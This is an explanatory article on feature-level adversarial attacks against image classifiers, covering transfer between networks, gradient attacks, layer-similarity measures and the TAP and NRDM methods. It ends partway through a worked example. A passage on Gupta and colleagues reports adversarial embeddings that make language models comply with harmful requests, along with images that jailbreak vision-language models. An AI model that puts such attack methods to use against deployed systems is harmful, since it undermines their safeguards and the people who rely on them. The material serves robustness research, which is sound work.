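# Feature-level adversarial attacks and the filtering of features that do not affect classification

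## Adversarial examples, transfer and the layers inside a classifier

A feature-level adversarial attack alters an image slightly so that a neural network misclassifies it. The attacker chooses the alteration by its effect on the activations in a network's middle layers, rather than on its final scores, in the hope that the image will also mislead networks the attacker cannot inspect. The earliest of these attacks treated all activations alike. Later ones try to filter out activations that do not affect the classification, so that the small change allowed to each pixel is not wasted on them.

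The subject goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found that a change hardly visible to a person could make an image classifier give a wrong answer. They named the altered images adversarial examples. To their surprise, some of these images also misled networks that had a different number of layers or were trained on different data.

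### What a classifier computes

An image classifier takes an array of numbers as input. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, each an integer from 0 to 255, so the array contains about 150,000 numbers. A classifier for ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used in most of this research, outputs 1,000 numbers, one for each category of object.

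A classifier computes its output from the image through a series of layers. In a convolutional network, the most common kind in this literature, each layer slides small filters across the array it receives. At each position, each filter computes a weighted sum of the values beneath it, and the layer then usually sets negative sums to zero. This produces a new array, called the layer's feature map, with one sheet of values for each filter. A neuron is one entry in that array. In ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, the feature map at the end of the third of four main stages has 1,024 sheets of 14 by 14 values, or 200,704 neurons. Vision transformers cut the image into patches and pass a list of numbers for each patch from layer to layer, and the terms "feature map" and "neuron" apply to them too.

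The last layer turns its input into logits, one score per class. A function called softmax converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

The network predicts the class with the highest logit. Training sets the filter weights, and an attack does not change them.

Write $x$ for the image and $f(x)$ for its logits. For any chosen layer the network splits into two parts,

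$$f(x) = g(h(x)),$$

where $h$ comprises the layers up to and including the chosen one and $g$ comprises the rest. So $h(x)$ is a feature map, and $g$ computes logits from it. The only condition is that everything $g$ needs must pass through the chosen layer. In a network such as ResNet-50, which has shortcuts that skip over layers, this means cutting between blocks and not inside one.

### Adversarial examples and transfer

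Suppose a network correctly classifies an image $x$ as class $y$. An adversarial example is an image $x'$ close to $x$ that the network assigns to a different class. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. Nearly all the experiments on feature filtering use untargeted attacks.

An attacker who knows a network's weights can search for $x'$ directly. An attacker who does not know them can make the image on a surrogate model, whose internals are known, and then try it on the victim model. Szegedy and colleagues measured how often this works on small networks that classify handwritten digits. Images made on a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons caused a 20.3% error rate in an otherwise similar network with layers of 100. Random noise of a greater average size caused no errors in the second network, so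 image degradation alone does not explain the effect. Transfer was uneven, however. The error rate was only 6.6% in the opposite direction, and a network of a different design misclassified 2.7% of the images made on the 200-neuron network.

The transfer success rate is the share of adversarial images made on the surrogate that the victim misclassifies. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a benchmark of more than a hundred attacks, define it over all the images the attack produces:

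$$\text{transfer success rate} = \frac{\text{adversarial images the victim misclassifies}}{\text{all adversarial images}}$$

*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a "fooling rate" that leaves out images that failed on the surrogate. If 723 of 1,000 images mislead the surrogate and 282 mislead the victim, the success rate over all images is 28.2%, while the fooling rate can be as high as 39%. The two rates are nearly equal when an attack almost never fails on the surrogate, so the choice matters mainly for attacks that are weak there. A victim may also misclassify some images before they are altered, so careful experiments start with images that every network in the study classifies correctly.

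### How much each pixel may change

"Close to $x$" needs a number. Most of this research limits the largest change to any single colour value:

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon$$

The usual value of $\epsilon$ is 16 on the scale from 0 to 255, or 16/255 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. A mid-grey value of 128 can then end anywhere from 112 to 144, a shift of up to about 6% of the full range. The limit applies to each value separately, so an attacker can change all 150,000 at once, moving each up or down by as much as 16.

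*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) limited changes to images to 16 or less because people would see such changes as slight noise, if they saw them at all, and because the attacks already caused many misclassifications in that range. The organisers of a 2017 competition at NIPS, a machine-learning conference, set limits between 4 and 16 to keep the distortion imperceptible (*CAAD 2018*, 2018).

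It is doubtful that a limit of 16 achieves that. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, note that the limit does not stop people from detecting a change. In their experiments, changes of between 2 and 16 also produced a small, reliable bias in which of two nearly identical images people picked as more like, say, a cat. Visibility also depends heavily on the attack. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which studies vision-language models, reports a test in which people looked for altered images among clean ones. They spotted 42% of the images altered by the paper's own attack at $\epsilon = 16$, and 27.4% at $\epsilon = 8$. In a second test, ten participants picked the 20 most altered-looking images out of 40, all made under the same limit of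 16. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and only about 30% of those from another. This test can only rank the attacks against each other, because participants had to flag half the images whatever they saw, but the gap is wide. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Image Examples*, used five computed measures of visibility and found that almost every attack designed for transfer left more visible traces than a basic attack under the same limit. Equal $\epsilon$ therefore makes two attacks comparable in only one respect, and one may transfer better partly because it changes the image more within the same limit.

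### Following the gradient

To find $x'$, the attacker usually increases the cross-entropy loss, $J(x, y) = -\log p_y$, which grows as the network gives the correct class a lower probability. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the rate at which the loss changes with each colour value in the image, and one backward pass through the network computes all of these rates.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that uses the gradient once. It moves each input value by the full $\epsilon$, up where its gradient is positive and down where it is negative. They reasoned that this would work because networks behave in a largely linear way. In a weighted sum $\sum_i w_i x_i$, moving every $x_i$ by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of $w_i$ raises the total by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. With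 150,000 terms, the total can rise by a large amount even though each individual change is small.

Kurakin and colleagues repeated the step with a smaller size $\alpha$ and recomputed the gradient each time. The result is I-FGSM, the iterative version:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{ x_t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x} J(x_t, y)\right) \right\}$$

The clipping operation keeps each pixel value within $\epsilon$ of its original value and between 0 and 255, moving any value outside this range to its nearest edge. A common setting is $\epsilon = 16$ with ten steps of 1.6, so a value reaches the limit of $\epsilon$ only if every step moves it in the same direction.

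Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added a running memory of past gradients. Their attack, MI-FGSM (some later papers call it MIM), keeps an accumulated direction $m_t$, with $m_0 = 0$:

$$m_{t+1} = \mu \, m_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{ x_t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(m_{t+1}) \right\}$$

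Gradient sizes vary considerably between steps, so each gradient is divided by the sum of its absolute values to put them all on one scale. Setting $\mu = 0$ removes the contribution of earlier gradients and reduces the method to I-FGSM. The usual setting is $\mu = 1$, which makes $m_{t+1}$ the sum of all the normalised gradients so far.

### Why success on the surrogate does not carry over

Dong and colleagues compared the three attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images at $\epsilon = 16$. They used Inception-v3, a convolutional network, to make the adversarial images and then tested them on three other networks. The figures are percentages of images misclassified.

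| Attack | Inception-v3 (surrogate) | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3 | 28.2 | 26.2 | 25.3 |
| I-FGSM | 100.0 | 22.8 | 19.9 | 16.2 |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0 | 48.8 | 48.0 | 35.6 |

I-FGSM always succeeded on the surrogate but transferred worse than the simpler one-step attack. This pattern has persisted beyond the networks used in 2017. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Wang and colleagues found that I-FGSM succeeded on 99.6% of images against ResNet-50 itself, but on 7.5% to 36.5% against seven other normally trained networks. Adding momentum raised that range to 14.5% to 57.9%.

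An attack succeeds on the surrogate because the attacker has its exact gradient and about 150,000 values to adjust, and needs only to raise one wrong logit above the correct one. Any perturbation that does this is enough, even one that works only because of the particular weights this network learned. Dong and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that has memorised its training data. Two networks may divide the space of images around a given photograph in broadly similar ways, but each also has small exceptional regions of its own, and an attack that greedily follows one network's gradient tends to end up in one of that network's regions.

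Some of their measurements fit this account well. The transfer success rate of I-FGSM fell as they raised the number of steps from one to ten. When they averaged the logits of three surrogates, I-FGSM misled Inception-v3, which was not one of the three, on 72.1% of images, compared with 26.7% to 37.8% when they used any one surrogate alone. This fits because a weakness peculiar to one surrogate is of little use against three at once. The evidence on momentum is less clear. Dong and colleagues showed that momentum makes successive steps more similar, which they think helps the attack escape the exceptional regions. They also acknowledge that more similar steps produce a larger total change within the same limit, and that this may help by itself.

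### Aiming at a layer in the middle

The split $f = g \circ h$ shows where the surrogate's peculiarities can enter. By the chain rule, the gradient that drives an attack on the logits is

$$\nabla_x J = \left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\right)^{\top} \left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial h}\right)^{\top} \nabla_z J,$$

where $z = f(x)$ are the logits. Every step passes through $g$, the later layers of the surrogate. A feature-level attack puts a different quantity in place of $J$. In the simplest form, which Zhao and colleagues give as the general pattern, the attacker maximises a distance between two feature maps:

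$$\max_{x'} \; d\left(h(x'), h(x)\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The gradient of this distance involves $h$ alone. The sign step, the momentum and the clipping can all stay as they were.

A feature-level attack still changes only pixels. The attacker chooses those changes using an objective computed from the activations of an intermediate layer. The victim model receives an ordinary image and computes its own activations from it.

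A feature-level attack changes the input image, so it can produce only the feature maps $h(x')$ of images within the pixel limit. Editing activations directly can also produce activations that no permitted image would, but it requires access to the inside of the running network, which an attacker does not have to a victim network. Szegedy and colleagues edited activations this way when they trained a small digit classifier, generating adversarial versions of each layer's output and using them to train the layers above.

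Here, "feature-level" attacks make small pixel changes chosen for their effect on a classifier's intermediate layer. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, use the term in an unrelated sense, for attacks that insert recognisable patterns into a picture. They alter the internal activations of an image generator, a separate network that produces pictures, so that it yields a patch with describable features such as coloured circles. The change can be conspicuous. Guided by such a patch, they pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee, and a classifier that had been 55% confident of a bee became 97% confident of a fly. They wanted to learn which associations a network has picked up. The method of Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, falls between the two. They also work through a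 generator, adjusting the compact code from which it rebuilds the image, but they penalise pixel changes above 16/255. They choose the code using the surrogate's ordinary classification loss.

Zhao and colleagues give the usual argument for targeting intermediate layers instead of logits, which is that information at the output is often specific to one model while features in the middle are more generic. Measurements can test this claim by comparing the features of separately trained networks. Even if it holds, a large change in $h(x)$ need not change the classification, because the output of $g$ may not depend on much of what changed. A second question is therefore whether an attacker can separate the features that affect the classification from the rest. The later attacks attempt this with a soft mask, which gives each neuron a weight estimated from the surrogate's own gradients. Those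 gradients pass back through $g$, so the mask may reintroduce some of the dependence on the surrogate's later layers that the attacker hoped to avoid by targeting $h$.

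## Measurements of what different networks have in common, layer by layer

The claim that separately trained classifiers share more in their middle layers than in their logits starts from the first layer, where networks that process photographs nearly always learn filters that detect edges or blobs of colour, whatever their task. The last layer has one output per class, so it must depend on the task. Features therefore change from general to task-specific somewhere in between, and an attacker who targets a layer before that change would disturb features that the victim network also computes.

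A surrogate and a victim usually have the same task. Two classifiers that each label 95% of test images correctly must agree on at least 90% of them, however different their inner layers are. Their logits also come in the same order because the training labels tie each one to a class, whereas the neurons in a middle layer have no fixed order. By these measures, the outputs are the most shared part of a network.

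The claim depends on what "shared" means. It can mean that a layer is useful for several tasks, or that two networks respond similarly to the same photographs. An attacker needs a third kind of sharing, in which one small pixel change disturbs both networks. The best-known measurements concern usefulness for other tasks and responses to unaltered images, so they are only indirect evidence about whether attacks transfer.

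### Reusing layers for another task

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, measured how useful each layer is for a second task. They split the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random into two groups of 500, A and B, and trained an eight-layer convolutional network on each. They copied the first few layers of the A network, froze the copied weights, added new layers with random weights on top and trained only the new layers on B. If the resulting network classified B as well as a network trained entirely on B, the copied features were general, at least with respect to B.

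Layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly. Copying up to layer 3 caused a slight drop in accuracy, and copying up to layers 4 to 7 caused a larger one. As a control, Yosinski and colleagues copied layers from the B network and retrained the rest on B, keeping the task the same. Accuracy unexpectedly still fell when they cut the network at layers 3 to 6, most of all at 4 and 5. They concluded that neighbouring layers had adjusted to each other during training in ways that the upper layers could not relearn alone. This effect accounts for most of the loss at layers 3 to 5, while most of the loss at layers 6 and 7 comes from features that are too specific to the original classes.

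The loss also grew with the difference between the tasks. By the last copied layer it was 8% for the random split, but 25% when one group contained man-made objects and the other natural ones.

These results support the view that early layers are general and late layers are specific to a set of classes. Two ImageNet classifiers have the same classes, so a late layer could be of little use for another task and still closely resemble the corresponding layer in another ImageNet classifier. The control is closer to the attacker's problem and less encouraging, because it suggests that a network's middle layers are fitted to the details of that particular network.

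### Matching neurons between networks

A more direct comparison uses networks that differ only in their random starting weights. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four such networks on ImageNet, each with five convolutional layers followed by three others. Their accuracies were almost identical, between 58.65% and 58.84%. For each channel in one network (a whole sheet of the feature map), Li and colleagues looked for the channel in the same layer of another network whose values correlated with it most strongly across the validation images. Many channels had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5:

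| Convolutional layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels without a match (%) | 17 | 37 | 63 | 92 | 75 |

If we measure shared structure by matching channels, these networks shared the most in the first layer and the least in the fourth. This does not fit the expectation that the middle of a network is its most generic part.

A second network with no matching channel may still have the feature, because two networks could compute the same information and divide it among their channels differently. Li and colleagues tested this by predicting each channel of one network from a weighted sum of the other network's channels. In the first two layers, a few channels were enough, on average 4.7 in layer 1 and 2.5 in layer 2. In layers 3 to 5, the predictions were poor even with no limit on the number of channels. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the features in those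 layers were unique to each network or whether their fitting procedure had failed to find the relationship.

### Centred kernel alignment

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, reached a more optimistic conclusion than earlier studies by defining similarity differently. They compared how each network relates one image to another. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018), one such earlier study, looked for groups of neurons in two networks that could reproduce each other and found only very small ones in intermediate layers.

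The method gives the same $n$ images to both networks. Let $X$ be a table of the first network's activations at some layer, with one row per image and one column per neuron, and let $Y$ be the same for a layer of the second network. Subtract from each column its average. The product $XX^{\top}$ is then an $n \times n$ table, in which each entry is the dot product of the activations for two images. A large entry means that the network responds to those two images in a similar way. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, measures how well the two tables agree:

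$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(XX^{\top}YY^{\top})}{\|XX^{\top}\|_F \, \|YY^{\top}\|_F} = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F \, \|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

Here $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a table's diagonal entries, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The first fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as long lists of numbers, and it lies between 0 and 1. The second fraction gives the same value by comparing every neuron in one network with every neuron in the other. If each layer had a single neuron, CKA would be the squared correlation between the two neurons.

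Reordering the neurons or rotating the activations does not change CKA. If $U$ is a rotation, then $(XU)(XU)^{\top} = XUU^{\top}X^{\top} = XX^{\top}$, so the table stays the same. Kornblith and colleagues chose not to extend this invariance to every invertible linear mixing of neurons. They proved that an index invariant to all such mixing gives the same score to all layers with at least as many neurons as test images, provided that the activations for those images are linearly independent. One ResNet-50 feature map has 200,704 neurons, about four times the number of ImageNet validation images, so such an index would be useless for it.

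One test of CKA, a measure of similarity between layers, used ten networks with the same ten-layer architecture, trained from different random weights on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each layer of one network, the test checked whether the most similar layer in another network was at the same depth. It was 99.3% of the time with CKA, compared with 45.4% with linear regression and between 1.4% and 15.1% with methods based on canonical correlation, an older statistical technique.

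This is consistent with the poor matches that Li and colleagues found in middle layers, because CKA can be high even if no single neuron has a counterpart. Also, the right layer only has to be more similar than the other layers to be picked out, so a success rate of 99.3% does not mean that corresponding layers are nearly identical.

Some other CKA results show more similarity in early layers than in later ones. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, were similar in their early layers but not in their later ones. Wider networks were more alike, and early layers became highly similar at smaller widths than later layers did. When Kornblith and colleagues compared networks with and without batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations, they found the largest difference in the last convolutional layer. But they left the logits out of the layer-matching test,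 so it did not compare middle layers with outputs.

Layers near the output may differ between networks in many details, but the relations between classes are largely the same. Two CIFAR-10 networks had about ten directions in common, the same as the number of classes, in the 64-neuron layer just before the logits. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, compared the weights that compute the logits. Each class has its own list of weights, and the angle between two lists determines how far evidence for one class also counts as evidence for the other. They trained five vision transformers from different random seeds on each of four image collections, with a narrow layer of varying size before the logits. The pattern of angles correlated at 0.80 to 0.99 between networks, and related classes such as cats and dogs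 lay close together.

CKA is also limited as a tool for studying attacks because it gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most across the test images. An adversarial change may push activations in directions where they hardly vary across ordinary photographs, and two networks could differ in those directions even if their CKA is close to 1. A high CKA on clean images is therefore only weak evidence that two networks will respond alike to an attack.

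### Why edits to activations fail to transfer

CKA does not change when activations are rotated, which matters a great deal to anyone who edits activations directly. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this in language models in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. Between pairs of independently developed models, CKA ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99, but the average cosine similarity was below 0.05 when they compared activations neuron by neuron, in each model's stored order. Versions of a single model trained further on different data scored above 0.99 on CKA and above 0.9 on cosine similarity.

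They then searched for lists of numbers, used instead of ordinary words, that made one model comply with harmful requests when inserted before the text. These lists mostly failed on independently developed models of the same width, but often worked on further-trained versions of the attacked model.

A simple mathematical case explains the difference. Suppose a network has a single output $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is a list of $H$ activations and $w$ the weights that read them. A second network stores the same information in a different form:

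$$\tilde{\phi}(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde{w} = Q^{\top}w$$

for some invertible matrix $Q$. The two networks have the same output for every image, since $\tilde{w} \cdot \tilde{\phi}(x) = w^{\top}QQ^{-1}\phi(x) = f(x)$. Any change to the pixels therefore affects both equally. But if the attacker adds $\delta$ to the activations, the first output changes by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second by $w \cdot Q\delta$. If, for example, the second network stores two neurons in the opposite order, an edit meant for a neuron that matters may end up on one that does not.

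Gupta and colleagues also calculated that when $Q$ is a random rotation, the edit that most harms the first network is as likely to help the second as to harm it. The average size of its effect on the second network is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ times its effect on the first, or 3.5% with $H = 512$ activations.

Gupta and colleagues' image experiment used ten ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their random seeds and had about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They took 20 images from one class and searched for a single change that would make a network assign them all to another chosen class. Changes to pixels worked about as well on other networks, or slightly less well. Changes added to the activations worked on the network under attack but rarely on others, even when they were optimised against several networks at once. Larger changes did more damage to the network under attack but did not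 improve transfer. Only changes at layer 1 occasionally transferred to some extent, perhaps because the networks did not yet differ much at that depth.

Gupta and colleagues call these edits "representation-space attacks". Feature-level attacks have a similar name but change pixels, so the paper's definitions place them among the attacks that can transfer. The experiments do not show how well feature-level attacks would transfer, because Gupta and colleagues chose their pixel changes using class probabilities rather than an intermediate layer.

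Their mathematical case does not settle that question either. If $Q$ is a rotation, the distance between the feature maps of $x'$ and $x$ is the same in both networks, so an attacker who maximises this distance would look for the same image on either one. If $Q$ also stretches some directions, the two searches might lead to different images, but each image would still affect both outputs equally because the networks are assumed to compute exactly the same function. Real networks do not, which is why an image can mislead a surrogate but not a victim.

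Attacks made in pixels do not always transfer between models either. Two earlier studies found that images designed to make one vision-language model produce harmful text hardly ever worked on others. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the component that converts image features into a form the language model can use, because its outputs differ widely between models. They therefore treat the image as if it were an edit to the language model's activations. On this account, transfer depends less on whether the attack changes pixels or activations than on whether the two models respond to the change in the same way.

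### Similar features and transfer in a controlled setting

Stevinson and colleagues tested this by varying how similar the features of two networks were and counting how many attacks transferred. In their artificial task, each input was a list of numbers between 0 and 1. Each number counted as evidence for one class, and the correct answer was the class with the largest total. The network had to compress its input into fewer numbers than there were classes, for example two numbers for seven classes, and then compute a logit for each class.

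Seven directions cannot all be perpendicular in a two-dimensional space, so evidence for one class also affects the scores of others. Researchers call this packing of many features into few dimensions superposition. An attacker can exploit it by making small changes to many inputs, including those for apparently irrelevant classes, so that the side effects add up to a wrong answer. Stevinson and colleagues found attacks by following the gradient, and these closely matched the direction they had calculated from the angles between features. When they gave the network as many dimensions as classes, the features became perpendicular and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

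The experiments varied how much the networks resembled each other by changing the training data. When neighbouring classes tended to be active together in a fixed cycle, networks with different random seeds arranged their features in nearly the same way, and the average transfer success rate was 98%. When the inputs were active in pairs, which fixed only part of the arrangement, the average was 33%. When all inputs were independent, the arrangements varied freely and the average was 5%. Each average is over 45 pairs of networks.

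These attacks changed the inputs, so unlike edits to activations, they still worked when the features were rotated. Stevinson and colleagues proved that two networks whose features differ only by a rotation have the same best attack, because that attack depends on the angles between features, which a rotation does not change. Their networks classified over 95% of inputs correctly, so any two of them agreed on at least 90%. The 5% result therefore suggests that networks can agree on nearly all ordinary inputs and still have very different weaknesses, which is a reason not to use shared labels as a measure of shared vulnerability.

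The experiment cannot show that features are a better target than logits, because the main version of the network is linear, with a single hidden layer. An input's effect on a class's logit is the dot product of that input's feature direction with the class's output weights, and Stevinson and colleagues found that these weights lined up with the class's own feature direction. The table of these effects is therefore almost the same as the table of dot products between features, so two of these networks with similar features must also have logits that respond similarly to any change in the input. A real classifier has many nonlinear layers between its middle features and its logits, so two classifiers with similar middle features could have logits that respond differently. Stevinson and colleagues tested image classifiers for signs of the same mechanism, but only at the layer that feeds the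 logits, and they leave intermediate layers to future work.

### Choosing the layer to attack

A layer sweep, in which an attacker targets one layer after another under the same pixel limit, tests the practical side of the claim. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, did this with targeted attacks on three convolutional networks, DenseNet-121, VGG-19 and ResNet-50. For each layer and each target class they trained a small network to estimate, from that layer's activations, the probability that an image belonged to the class. The attack then changed the pixels to raise this probability. Their most successful version also rewarded distance from the original features:

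$$\max_{x'} \; p\left(y_{\text{target}} \mid h(x')\right) + \eta \, \frac{\|h(x') - h(x)\|_2}{\|h(x)\|_2}$$

The constant $\eta$ sets the weight of the second term. Inkawhich and colleagues first ran the attack with ten classes, at layers from near the input to the logits, with $\epsilon$ at 16/255. For each surrogate, the attack transferred best when run at an intermediate layer. At that layer, the victim models assigned an average of 34% of images to the target class with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, 18% with ResNet-50 and 2.3% with VGG-19.

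They then used the best layers of the two stronger surrogates to attack all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The figures are the percentages of images that the victim assigned to the target class.

| Surrogate | Victim | Momentum attack on the output | Attack on the best middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | 1.4 | 29.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | 2.2 | 30.9 |
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 2.9 | 24.3 |
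| ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | 1.3 | 15.9 |

The gap is large, but the two attacks differ in both objective and layer. The ten-class sweep is better evidence about depth because it uses the same objective at every layer and includes the logits.

Inkawhich and colleagues hypothesize that the best layer is where features change from task-specific to model-specific. They suggest that early layers have not yet formed the concepts that define the classes, and that later layers process those concepts in ways that suit only the particular network. They link this hypothesis to the work of Yosinski and Li, but the link is loose, because Yosinski and colleagues measured specificity to a set of classes, and the matches that Li and colleagues found were already scarce by the third convolutional layer. Inkawhich and colleagues also locate the change by finding where transfer peaks, so the peak cannot serve as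 evidence for the hypothesis. A sweep across layers leaves other explanations open. The small networks may be more accurate at some layers than at others, or an attack on a middle layer may change the image more within the same limit.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in ResNet-50, which has four main stages. Of the stages they attacked, the second (conv3_x) gave the most transferable attacks and the last (conv5_x) gave the least transferable.

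The sweeps favour the middle layers as targets, although the first layer would be best if only similarity between networks mattered. The measurements of Yosinski, Li and Kornblith all show that the first layer is highly shared. A likely reason for the sweeps' result is that a change to edges and colours in the first layer may disappear before it reaches the logits. Choosing a layer would then mean compromising between features that the victim also has and features that its decision depends on.

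No similarity measure yet predicts where that compromise lies, so attackers find the layer by trial. Inkawhich and colleagues found that, for each surrogate, success varied with depth in the same way whichever network was the victim, so an attacker without access to the victim could test the layers against another network and keep the best one. Their victims were all convolutional networks, and a different layer might be best against a vision transformer. In published comparisons, an attack whose inventors tuned its layer has an advantage over a rival that they ran at a default layer.

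## Experiments that push all features away from their clean values

A layer sweep helps an attacker choose a layer, but not which changes to make there. In 2018 and 2019, researchers proposed five attacks that alter a feature map without estimating how much each neuron affects the classification. Most of them push activations away from their clean values, meaning their values on the unaltered image. They differ mainly in what else, if anything, guides the change.

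### TAP: feature distance plus the classification loss

Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2018), in *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, kept the cross-entropy loss and added two terms. Their attack, TAP, maximises

$$J(x', y) + \lambda \sum_{\ell} \left\| T(h_\ell(x')) - T(h_\ell(x)) \right\|_2 + \eta \sum_i \left| R_i(x' - x) \right|$$

within the usual pixel limit. The middle term adds up feature distances over the layers $\ell$, all of them in most of the networks tested. They gave two reasons for including it. The gradient of the loss can become extremely small on its way back through a deep network, whereas the distance at an intermediate layer has a shorter path to the pixels. They also expected a large change in the features to cause a large change in the output.

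The function $T$ scales each layer's activations to run from 0 to 1, then takes the square root of each activation's size and keeps its sign. A rise from 0 to 0.01 then counts as 0.1, while a rise from 0.81 to 0.82 counts as less than 0.006. TAP therefore gives more weight to changes in neurons that were almost inactive, whether or not those neurons affect the classification.

The last term rewards smooth changes. $R_i$ is the average change in a 3-by-3 block of pixels. If all nine pixels rise by 16, the average is 16, but if they alternate between +16 and −16 in a chessboard pattern, the average has a magnitude of less than 2. Zhou and colleagues reasoned that a network's filters average out fine-grained noise, so a smoother change is more likely to survive in another network.

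They tested TAP with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and $\epsilon = 16$. The table shows the percentage of images that each victim misclassified.

| Victim | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 32.3 | 52.7 | 77.9 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 29.8 | 49.3 | 75.3 |
| ResNet-v2 | 23.2 | 38.2 | 53.1 |
| VGG-16 | 34.0 | 54.1 | 70.6 |

These figures include images that the victim models misclassified without any attack, from none for Inception-ResNet-v2 to 13.2% for VGG-16. The advantage also depended on the surrogate. When the surrogate was VGG-16, a much shallower network, TAP misled Inception-v4 slightly less often than I-FGSM did (71.9% against 75.5%). Zhou and colleagues point out that gradients in VGG-16 are already far larger, so the distance term has less to correct.

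They also removed the terms one at a time. Adding only the distance term to the loss greatly increased transfer to normally trained victims but barely helped against adversarially trained ones, which learn from adversarial images with their correct labels. The smoothing term helped against those victims. Raising $\lambda$ made TAP stronger against normally trained networks and weaker against adversarially trained ones.

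### NRDM: feature distance alone

TAP's loss still needs a class label. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2018) dropped both the label and that loss in *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric*. Their neural representation distortion method (NRDM) maximises the squared distance $\| h(x') - h(x) \|_2^2$ at one layer, within the usual pixel limit.

The distance is at its minimum of zero when $x' = x$, so the gradient there gives no direction to follow. The attack therefore starts by adding random noise. It then takes up to 100 steps of the full 16, clipping the image after each one.

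The idea came from a pattern in older attacks. I-FGSM transfers worse the more steps it takes, and Naseer and colleagues found that the distance between clean and adversarial features at the intermediate layer also shrinks with more steps. The distance did not shrink with MI-FGSM, which transfers better. A correlation between two attacks is weak evidence that distance causes transfer, but NRDM tests this by maximising the distance directly.

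They used VGG-16 as the surrogate and attacked a layer in its third block. The comparison included DIM, an attack that randomly resizes and pads the image before computing gradients. The figures are again percentages of images misclassified.

| Victim | MI-FGSM | DIM | NRDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 83.1 | 87.1 | 94.9 |
| Inception-v4 | 81.3 | 84.8 | 93.8 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 73.9 | 80.3 | 86.4 |
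| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 61.2 | 68.4 | 72.3 |
| Inception-v3, ens3 | 57.5 | 67.9 | 45.8 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, ens | 35.8 | 43.7 | 24.7 |

The victims in the last two rows underwent ensemble adversarial training, which uses adversarial images made on several other networks ("ens3" means three). NRDM was the weakest of the three attacks on these two victims and the strongest on the others in the table. It was also the weakest on VGG-19, a close relative of the surrogate, although all three attacks misled that network on more than 95% of images. According to Naseer and colleagues, NRDM is weak against ensemble adversarial training because it lacks the information about class boundaries that MI-FGSM and DIM get from the loss. Its success on the other adversarially trained Inception-v3 suggests this cannot be the whole explanation.

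NRDM ran for ten times as many steps as the competing attacks, but this probably does not explain its better results, because MI-FGSM and DIM had reached their full strength within ten steps. The choice of surrogate may matter more. Naseer and colleagues say that Inception and ResNet networks do not allow enough distortion within the pixel limit for this kind of attack.

An attack that does not use labels can also target networks that do not classify. Adversarial images made on VGG-16 reduced the average precision of RetinaNet, which locates objects in photographs, from 53.8% to 5.2%.

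### What distance rewards in a two-pixel image

NRDM's objective is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose an image has two pixels, $(x_1, x_2) = (1, 1)$, and a layer computes two features from it:

$$r = x_1 + x_2, \qquad u = 4(x_1 - x_2)$$

The score of the correct class is $r$, so $r$ is relevant to the decision and $u$ is irrelevant. On the clean image, $r = 2$ and $u = 0$. The attacker may move each pixel by up to 0.1.

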